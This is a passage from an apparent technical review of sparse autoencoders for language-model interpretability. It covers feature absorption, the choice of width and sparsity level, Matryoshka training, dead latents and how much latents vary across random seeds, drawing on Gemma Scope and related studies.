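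One study trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the raw activation vector, to detect each first letter. It then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe's. Many of these latents looked like clean detectors for one letter, but none of the SAEs performed as well as the probes. Some of the first-letter information in the activations was therefore missing from the latent that seemed to represent it.

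For example, in a layer 3 SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 is active on most words that begin with S (F1 score 0.81) but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active there instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction.

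Setting latent 1085, the latent for "short", to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for answering "S", far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. So this latent carries the information that the word begins with S, and the model uses that information.

They measured how often this happens in four steps:

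1. Find the latents that track a letter, counting an additional latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents is active.
3. Estimate how much each of the latents that are active on such a word contributes to the model's preference for the right letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has a clearly larger effect than all the others and its direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's.

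The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. It differed a lot between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to a BatchTopK SAE from SAEBench, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. Its absorption rate was 0.49. For about half of the words whose first letter could be read from the activations, the latents for that letter were inactive and another latent represented the letter instead.

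The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the general latent is weakly active or several latents together absorb the feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent on the word itself no longer changes the answer.

First letters may be an unusually bad case, though. A word's first letter never changes, so a latent for a single word covers only cases that also belong to the concept for its first letter. A concept such as deception has less regular boundaries and may lose fewer cases to absorption. The artificial tests suggest that it would still show partial absorption, but nobody can check this as thoroughly because there is no complete list of deceptive texts.

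Splitting is easier to handle than absorption. In one SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 0, latent 7112 responds to words beginning with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to words beginning with a capital "L". Using both instead of one raised the F1 score noticeably, and a user who notices the split can combine them. With absorption, the missing cases may be spread over dozens of latents for individual words, each of which seems to be about something else.

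### Is any width the right one?

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only adds concepts, in which case a large enough one would eventually contain them all. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by stitching, which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent is called novel if adding it reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, because it supplies information that was missing. It is called a reconstruction latent if the error increases, because the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut the paper counts a latent as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every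 direction in the smaller SAE. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the cut-off is 0.4.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE were novel compared with the smallest, which has 768 latents. One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE has no similar latent, and its average error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 on inputs where the "make sure" latent is active. The larger SAE's error rises by only half as much on the same inputs. The smallest SAE's error therefore comes partly from missing information, not just from imprecise directions.

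Reconstruction latents have to be swapped in for existing latents rather than simply added. Leask and colleagues grouped each one with the latents it resembled in the smaller SAE, then replaced the smaller SAE's latents in each group with the reconstruction latents. They turned the 768-latent SAE step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. Adding latents increased L0, while swapping them reduced it on average, and both improved reconstruction on average. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations, such as "blue square".

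To see whether latents could be broken down further, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The last part looks like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in "short".

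A language model could also often identify a latent from descriptions of its parts, picking the right one out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so a wide dictionary consists partly of combinations of a narrow dictionary's latents.

This is good evidence against treating a wide SAE's latents as the smallest units, but it doesn't prove that the model has no separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, which left much of what distinguishes one latent from another unexplained. A model could also have a real Einstein feature whose direction lies close to those for scientists and famous people because the overlap is useful. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test whether the model uses the part of the Einstein latent's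 direction that the meta-SAE didn't explain.

Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. They advise trying several widths and using the one that suits the task. The number of latents for a subject therefore doesn't measure how finely the model divides it. If an SAE has 12 latents for cooking, an SAE of a different width trained on the same model might have three or 50.

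### Matryoshka training

Trying several widths is expensive for the makers of a suite, who have to train them all. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put several widths into one dictionary and also make absorption less attractive. Bussmann and colleagues trained theirs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and nested widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. For each batch of activation vectors, training goes as follows:

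1. The encoder runs once and determines which of the 65,536 latents are active.
2. The decoder rebuilds each vector using only the active latents among the first 2,048, and the SAE's error is recorded.
3. The decoder adds the active latents up to number 6,144 and the error is recorded again, and so on up to the full width.
4. Training reduces the sum of the five errors.

As a formula, with $\hat{x}_m$ as the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

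$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they have to be useful without the rest, which favours general concepts. Later latents contribute to fewer reconstructions and can specialize.

The Eiffel Tower example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "France" latent is in the first group, the "Eiffel Tower" latent is in the second, and each active latent adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the loss. With separate latents, the first group reconstructs $f$ on a token about the Eiffel Tower but misses $e$, for a squared error of 1. With absorption, the "France" latent is inactive on that token, so the first group misses both, for a squared error of 2. Since 1% of tokens are about the Eiffel Tower, absorption adds 0.01 to the average error and reduces the average penalty by 0.01$\lambda$. It therefore increases the loss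 whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.

The protection against absorption depends on the two latents being in different groups. If both were among the first 2,048, every reconstruction would include both or neither, and absorption would reduce the number of active latents without making any reconstruction worse, as in an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the nested widths at random for each batch, which separates any two latents some of the time, but fixed widths scored slightly better.

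They compared their SAEs with six other designs from SAEBench, using the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results against the standard BatchTopK SAE were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Chanin's audit found that some SAEBench scores change considerably with the random seed, but even the noisiest varied by far less than this tenfold difference. The Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction, although the language model's loss was about the same at higher L0 values. They also took about 50% longer to train. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they stayed level or improved on almost all measures, while the other designs often got worse.

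The same thing happened in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent covered "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest equivalent was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one without these gaps.

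Matryoshka training doesn't establish which latents are the right ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. Developers also choose the nested widths, and a different set could move the boundary between general and specific latents.

### What this means for Gemma Scope 2

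McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, so a latent's index is somewhat informative, unlike in Gemma Scope. Latents with low indices are active considerably more often on average, as we would expect if they were more general. But a latent that is rarely active can still have a low index.

We can't assume the suite has an absorption rate of 0.05. McDougall and colleagues don't report a rate or the nested widths they used, and they list it as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. Their SAEs also differ from those of Bussmann and colleagues in activation function, penalties and language model. A user who needs a latent to be active on every instance of a concept could run the first-letter test on the SAE they plan to use, though a good result for letters would be only indirect evidence about other concepts.

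As with dense latents, a gap that appears in Gemma Scope but not in Gemma Scope 2 could come from the difference in training method rather than the difference in language model. Running the Gemma 2 SAEs from *a bunch of matryoshka saes* on the same texts as Gemma Scope would partly check this, because it holds the language model constant.

### A rule for choosing a width

The safest approach is to collect test texts before looking at any latents. These should include typical and unusual cases of the concept, along with similar texts that don't contain it. We can then choose the narrowest SAE in which one latent, or a small group, is active on nearly all the texts that contain the concept and few of those that don't. We prefer narrower SAEs because they have fewer specific latents that could absorb some of the concept's cases. For a broad concept, such as a language or a refusal, it makes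 sense to start with the narrowest width available. A specific concept, such as a particular person or chemical, may not have a latent until the dictionary is much larger.

Chanin and colleagues found some support for this in an editing test. They switched off the latent for a word's true first letter, switched on the latent for another letter, and checked whether the model's answer changed. The edits worked better in SAEs with 16,384 latents than in those with 65,536. A user who only wants accurate reconstruction should still choose the widest SAE.

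Whatever width we choose, we should repeat the search at a neighbouring width with about the same L0, so that only the width changes. When the general latent for a concept is inactive on a text that contains the concept, it helps to check which latents are active there and whether any has a similar direction. If one does, we can test whether it carries the missing concept by removing it and measuring the effect on the model's output.

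With only one width, we can report that the SAE has a latent that activates on certain texts and how many of our test cases it covers. We can also report that adding the latent's direction changes what the model does, since this tests the model directly. But the direction may contain more than the latent's description suggests. For example, steering with the latent for "short" would also add some of "starts with S".

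Results from an SAE of one width aren't enough to show that a model lacks a concept, or that it treats two concepts as separate. Suppose the 262,144-latent SAE for a Gemma 3 chat model has one latent for refusing questions about weapons and another for refusing medical questions, while the 16,384-latent SAE has a single latent that covers both. The division may come from the width rather than from the model having two ways of refusing. To find out, we would need to test whether changing one kind of refusal in the model leaves the other intact.

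## Choosing the sparsity level

Both Gemma Scope suites offer several L0 values at the same site and width, so users have to choose a sparsity level as well as a width. Most papers treat this choice as a trade-off: more active latents improve reconstruction but give users a longer list to read. Recent experiments suggest that an SAE with too few active latents may also merge concepts that the model represents separately.

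### Three ways to set L0

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with a range of penalties $\lambda$ and measured the L0 each produced, rather than setting the L0 directly. At layer 20 of the 9B model, for example, a $\lambda$ of 0.0006 gave an L0 of about 50. The same penalty can give a different L0 at another site, so users often can't find SAEs with exactly the same L0 at two layers.

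Gao and colleagues set L0 directly by choosing $k$. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept the JumpReLU activation function but replaced the flat penalty with a quadratic one around a target $L_0^*$:

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\,\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^*\big)^2$$

Here $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active latents. With a target of 100, the penalty is zero at 100 active latents, $50\lambda$ at either 50 or 150, and $200\lambda$ at 200. It therefore discourages using too few latents as well as too many, whereas the flat penalty is always lower when fewer latents are active.

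McDougall and colleagues describe the target as an expected value, meaning an average over tokens, but the printed formula applies to a single token, so it is unclear which version training used. If training applied the formula to each token, with a target of 100 active latents, a token with 50 and another with 150 would both incur a penalty, and the SAE would move towards a fixed count, as in TopK. If training used the average, the two tokens would balance out. Users who need the count to vary with the complexity of the text should check how much it does in their SAE.

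The second detail is the factor $2/L_0^*$, which is meant to make the pressure on L0 roughly equal to that of the flat penalty when L0 is twice the target. The printed formula gives a pressure of $4\lambda$ at that point, not $\lambda$. This discrepancy matters for reproducing the training, but not for using the finished SAEs.

### OpenAI's sweep over k

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with many combinations of width and $k$, and tested the latents in three ways.

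The first test used 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels, covering properties such as sentiment and language. Each dataset's score came from fitting a simple classifier to every latent separately and keeping the best result. As $k$ increased, the scores first improved and then got worse. The classifiers used each latent's value before TopK was applied, so the test measures whether the latent's direction tracks a property, even on tokens where TopK would set the latent to zero.

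The second test looked for simple explanations of when a latent activates. An algorithm took a text that activated the latent and found the shortest ending that still activated it at half strength or more, then checked which of the remaining tokens could be replaced with filler. This produced short patterns with gaps, which the researchers compared with the latent's activations on other text. The patterns generally fitted best when $k$ was small.

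In the third test, they removed one active latent at a time and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed, at that position and later ones. They summarized the list of changes $d$ as an effective number of affected tokens:

$$\left(\frac{\sum_i |d_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}\right)^2$$

If three scores change by 1 and the rest stay the same, the measure equals $(3/\sqrt{3})^2 = 3$. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10 to 14% of the possible tokens, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the residual stream. Latents from SAEs with a larger $k$ had narrower effects, up to a point.

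| Measure | As $k$ increases | At $k = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best latent for each of 61 classification tasks | improves, then worsens | worse |
| Fit of short token patterns | worsens | good in the narrowest SAE, because many latents are active on most tokens |
| Narrowness of a latent's effect on predictions | improves | worse |

No value of $k$ was best on every measure. Users have reason to prefer a low L0 if they want latents with simple descriptions, and a higher one if they want to classify texts or edit the model's behaviour.

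The trends break down at $k = 512$ because the activation vectors of GPT-2 small have only 768 entries. Any 768 independent directions can rebuild such a vector exactly, so an SAE with 512 active latents hardly needs a sparse solution. It can use many of the same latents on every token, aligned with the directions in which activations vary most. Gao and colleagues saw the first signs of this at around $k = 256$. For Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, the equivalent of $k = 512$ would be an L0 of about 1,500. Google's suites have far lower L0 values, so the more relevant risk for their users is an L0 that is too low.

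### Why a low L0 merges concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which depends on how many features the model has active on an average token. When L0 is below that value, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent.

A small case from their proof shows why. Suppose a model has one feature for France and another for wine, with perpendicular directions of length 1. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per token. We can compare a pure "France" latent with one whose direction is three parts France to two parts wine:

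| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, pure latent | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| France only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| France and wine | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The pure latent is correct, but it loses all the information about wine whenever both features are present. The mixed latent wrongly adds some of the wine feature to text that is only about France, yet its average error is less than half as large. Training minimizes average error, so it favours the mixed latent.

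Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this a form of feature hedging, a term from their earlier work on SAEs with too few latents. If an SAE has no latent for wine, the "France" latent can also reduce the reconstruction error by including part of the wine feature. Hedging needs only two correlated concepts, whereas absorption needs a general concept and a more specific one.

### Experiments with known features

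To test the argument, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from five features, each present 40% of the time, for an average of two per token. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. They then initialized a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and four of its latents picked up a component of the first feature.

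When the correlation was negative, the same four latents picked up a negative component. The researchers give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely appear together. Most pairs of concepts rarely appear together in ordinary text, so the problem could affect nearly every latent.

The proof doesn't fully explain these results. It covers a simpler SAE without offsets, and its formula implies that any two features that ever appear together will mix positively, but in the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix. The trained SAEs had offsets, which can account for a feature's average contribution, and this may be why only the correlations mattered.

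A larger test used 50 features with random correlations and an average of 11 active per token. The SAE with an L0 of 11 found all 50. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features but many were still correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 mixing affected every latent. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions and limited to five active latents.

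Comparing SAEs by reconstruction at equal L0, as all the suite makers do, therefore makes the correct dictionary look worse than the wrong one. The earlier comparisons between TopK, JumpReLU and other activation functions used this method. If their L0 values were too low, a better score could partly reflect more effective mixing.

Starting training with too low an L0 also caused errors that persisted after L0 was raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, whereas the SAE learned the correct features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11. Both Gemma Scope suites used a sparsity penalty that increased gradually from zero, which should bring L0 down from above, but this helps only if the final L0 isn't too low.

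### Evidence from language models

With a real model, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the SAE's decoder, using the average similarity between the directions of all pairs of latents:

$$c_{dec} = \text{average over all pairs } i \ne j \text{ of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If many latents each contain part of the same feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{dec}$ increases. In the artificial data, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0.

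In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0 values, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply for both models once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also classified texts best at around that L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU SAEs had their lowest $c_{dec}$ at an L0 of about 250 to 300, and they were less affected than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was too high.

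But a single best L0 may not exist. At layer 12, a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 seemed to have some latents cleaner than those at an L0 of 200 and others more mixed. The researchers suspect that an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU can partly avoid this problem because each latent has its own threshold.

The best L0 also depends on width. In another artificial test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features. Its latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. Even then, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent. An L0 that suits an SAE with 262,144 latents may therefore be too high for one with 16,384.

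The researchers collected the L0 values of public SAEs listed on both Neuronpedia and the SAELens library. Most were below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. This is a large extrapolation, since they measured the best L0 at only a few layers of two small models, while the public SAEs cover many models, sites and widths. They also warn that $c_{dec}$ is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range of L0, which makes it better for ruling out a very low L0 than for identifying the best one.

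It is also uncertain how much a low L0 hurts in practice. The classification scores plotted for layer 12 range from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, so a poor choice lowers the average score without making the latents useless. The effect on steering could be larger. Adding a mixed latent's direction to the residual stream pushes the model towards several concepts at once, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is one reason steering with SAEs often disappoints.

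### How this fits with Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues report that a higher L0 improves reconstruction in Gemma Scope 2 "without having a significant impact on latent interpretability". Their published results cover the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B. They scored interpretability by having a language model explain a latent and then predict which texts activate it.

This is consistent with the claim that a low L0 causes mixing, because the test probably wouldn't detect mixing. If a latent's decoder direction is mostly France with some wine, the latent is still active mainly on text about France, so "text about France" predicts its activations well. The test doesn't examine the decoder direction. Interpretability scores could therefore stay level from an L0 of 10 to 150 even if the latents became much less mixed over that range.

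Gao and colleagues did find that latents were easier to explain at a low $k$, but their explanations were short token patterns, which can't describe much beyond particular words and phrases. A language model can write an explanation for a broader concept, which may be why McDougall and colleagues found little difference.

Both Google's results and those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support choosing a fairly high L0 when there is no specific reason to choose a low one. So does the higher absorption rate in Gemma Scope's sparser SAEs. At most layers of Gemma Scope 2, though, half of the SAEs have a target L0 of 10. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK latents at that L0 showed clear signs of mixing. That result may not apply to Gemma Scope 2, which uses different language models, a different activation function and Matryoshka training.

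Matryoshka training could make hedging worse. The first group of latents has to reconstruct activations on its own, like a narrow SAE. Including parts of correlated features in its latents would reduce its error, even though later groups have room for those features.

### Where the defaults lead

The documentation influences which L0 people use. On the model card for the 4B chat model in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues recommend a medium L0 (30 to 60) and a width of about 65,000 or 262,000. But the sample code on the same card loads an SAE with a small L0 (10 to 20) and 16,384 latents. Someone who copies the code and corrects only the layer number gets an SAE that is both sparser and narrower than recommended. Both L0 ranges are below the 200 or more that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for Gemma 2 2B.

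New users are likely to start with the settings in the documentation, though they may end up using others. Ferrando and colleagues used the default sparsity level at each layer, and the main analysis in the study of auto-interpretation labels used the same width and L0 as the sample code. Unless researchers also check other sparsity levels, as the label study did, several papers that agree with one another may all be describing the same narrow range of L0.

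### Repeating a search at two sparsity levels

Anyone with a finding from one SAE can test whether it depends on L0 by repeating the search at the lowest and highest released values. For the four-layer sweep in Gemma Scope 2, these are targets of 10 and 150. The steps are as follows:

1. Keep the language model, layer, site and width the same, and look up the exact L0 of both SAEs.
2. Run the same test texts through both. Include texts with the concept, texts without it, and texts that contain only things that often accompany it.
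3. In each SAE, find the latent that best separates the texts with the concept from the others. Record how many cases it misses and how often it is wrongly active.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder directions.
5. If the finding involves steering, repeat it with both directions, adding vectors of the same length.

Suppose we are studying refusals in a Gemma 3 chat model, and the best latent at an L0 of 10 has a direction equal to 0.9 times a refusal direction plus 0.44 times a medicine direction. Steering with 10 times the latent's direction also adds 4.4 times the medicine direction, so the model may start to discuss symptoms. If the best latent at an L0 of 150 causes the same refusals without the medical content, the link between refusals and medicine came from the sparser SAE. Testing the mixed latent on medical texts without refusals might not have revealed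 this, because the latent could stay below its threshold on them.

If both SAEs have a latent with a similar direction and similar effects, the finding holds across the released range of L0. It could still depend on something both SAEs share, such as their training text, and both L0 values could be too low. If a latent appears only at the higher L0, the sparser SAE may have merged the concept with others or left it out. If it appears only at the lower L0, it may be a mixture that the denser SAE has separated, so it's worth checking whether several of the denser SAE's latents add up to a similar direction.

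Users can also compute $c_{dec}$ from the decoder weights alone for every released L0 at the same site and width. A much higher value at the lowest L0 would be a reason to trust the other SAEs more. A paper is most useful if it reports results at both the lowest and highest L0, with the exact L0 values and the index of each latent, even if the main analysis uses an L0 in between.

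## Screening for dead and unstable latents

An SAE's width counts all its latents, including any dead ones, which never activate on any text. Unstable latents do activate, but they exist only because of the random initialization and would not reappear if the makers retrained the SAE with a different one. Both problems affect what a user can conclude from finding a latent or failing to find one.

### How latents die

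An SAE's latents start with random directions. Training adjusts a latent only on tokens where it is active, because it adds nothing to the reconstruction on other tokens. In a TopK SAE, a latent that never ranks in the top $k$ therefore stays as it is, while the active latents keep improving and become harder to displace. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the sparsity penalty can push a latent below its cut-off on every token, so that it also stops changing.

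Gao and colleagues follow Anthropic in counting a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. When they trained an SAE with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without trying to prevent dead latents, up to 90% of its latents died. The dead latents wasted computing power and made reconstruction substantially worse.

OpenAI's first remedy for dead latents is to initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Training can then change the two separately. This probably helps because the latent is useful from the start. If the directions were unrelated, activating the latent would add error, and training would push it towards inactivity.

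The second remedy, called AuxK, gives dead latents a task of their own:

1. Flag every latent that has not activated in the last 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the live latents leave.
3. Take the flagged latents with the largest values on that token, typically 512 of them, and use them to build an approximation $\hat{e}$ of the error.
4. Add a small multiple of the remaining error to the loss:

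$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Training now moves the flagged latents towards what the live latents fail to reconstruct, until some of them activate strongly enough to be among the top $k$. This adds about 10% to training compute. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE were dead.

Anthropic's largest SAE for its Claude 3 Sonnet model had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive. OpenAI's SAE was less than half as wide but had about 15 million live latents, so comparing the two by width would give the wrong idea of which had more live latents.

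The activation function doesn't fully explain such differences. In OpenAI's comparisons on GPT-2 small, the ReLU SAEs had about as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer, but the researchers had restarted the dead latents four times during training.

### Counting the live latents in a suite

The 7% figure applies to an SAE that outsiders can't download. For OpenAI's other TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues say only that AuxK removed almost all dead latents by the end of training. McDougall and colleagues used the first remedy in Gemma Scope 2, initializing each encoder as a copy of its decoder. They plot how often latents were active over about 51 million tokens but don't say how many were dead.

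Users who can run the SAE can count its dead latents themselves. They need to run it on at least 10 million tokens of text similar to its training text, leave out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a document, and record how often each latent is active. Latents that are never active are dead by OpenAI's definition.

Using too small a sample inflates the count of dead latents. Suppose a latent activates on one token in a million, at random. It has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of a million tokens, but only a 0.005% chance in a sample of 10 million. Real activations cluster in a few documents, so detecting rare latents takes even more text.

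Whether a latent appears dead also depends on the text used to count its activations. A chat SAE in Gemma Scope 2 may still have latents from its base SAE for material that rarely comes up in conversations, such as Latin plant names. These latents would appear dead on chat transcripts but might not on web pages.

The number of dead latents matters most when we compare SAEs of different widths. If half the latents in a 262,144-latent SAE were dead, it would have only eight times as many working latents as a fully live 16,384-latent SAE, not 16 times. A missing latent for a rare concept would then be weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept. AuxK also makes it hard for an SAE to keep a latent for anything rarer than one token in 10 million, because it treats such a latent as dead and starts training it to represent something else.

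### Retraining with another random seed

A random seed is the number that determines an SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

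Latent numbering doesn't carry over between SAEs, so Paulo and Belrose first paired up the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both runs paired it with the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

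Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia with different random seeds and found that they shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Runs overlapped less when the SAEs were wider or had more active latents, and more when they were trained for longer.

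On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs, which both use an L1 penalty, learned more of the same latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For latent $i$ of one SAE, with decoder direction $d_i$, they computed

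$$\hat{p}_i = \text{share of the other 95 SAEs that have a latent } j \text{ with } \cos(d_i, d_j) \ge 0.7$$

They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The average was about 75%. This is well above the 42% for Pythia, but the two figures aren't comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder directions to match and used a different model, site and width. They also tested other designs at the same layer and width:

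| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

JumpReLU, which Google uses, had about a third as many unstable latents as TopK at a similar L0, with almost the same reconstruction. ReLU was the most reproducible but explained the least variance.

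In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 56.3% of latents were stable and only 1.3% were unstable, meaning that they almost never recurred across runs. The other 42% or so appeared in some runs but not reliably. A user who picks a latent at random therefore has a considerable chance of getting one that would be missing from the next run.

### What more training data changes

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small samples of activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to that of the larger runs at 25 million tokens, and often at 5 million. The latents took far longer to settle. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these are the shares of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a match with the 500-million-token SAE:

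| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The matching criterion is much looser without the similarity threshold. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings already gave the same match for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. But matched latents can have little in common. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

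This experiment varied the amount of data but may not have varied the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same index, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. The agreement could be even lower with different seeds.

A shortage of data on this scale is a concern for SAEs that individuals train cheaply and publish with good reconstruction scores, but not for Gemma Scope, where Google trained even the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens. More data doesn't solve the problem completely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs for longer, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

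### How different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well

Suppose part of a model's activation vector has three entries, and two SAEs each have three latents for it:

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| Latent 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
| Latent 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

SAE A and SAE B can both rebuild the vector (2, 2, 5) exactly, A with activations of 2, 2 and 5 and B with activations of 1, 4 and 4. They have the same reconstruction error and L0. But the highest cosine similarity between any latent in A and any in B is 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule they share no latents.

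Sparsity can determine which SAE training favours. If some tokens have the vector (1, 0, 0), SAE A rebuilds them with one latent, while SAE B would need a negative activation, which it can't have. Training then favours SAE A. But if the three parts nearly always occur together, the training loss differs little between the sets of directions, and the starting weights can determine which set results.

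Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable latents from different training runs cover roughly the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and the main dimensions they occupied in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in another.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data, where the true features are known, to check that crowding many features into a few dimensions can make latents unstable. They generated 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane. This shows that such crowding is enough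 to cause instability but, as they acknowledge, not that it causes all of the instability in real models.

### Reproducible latents can still be wrong

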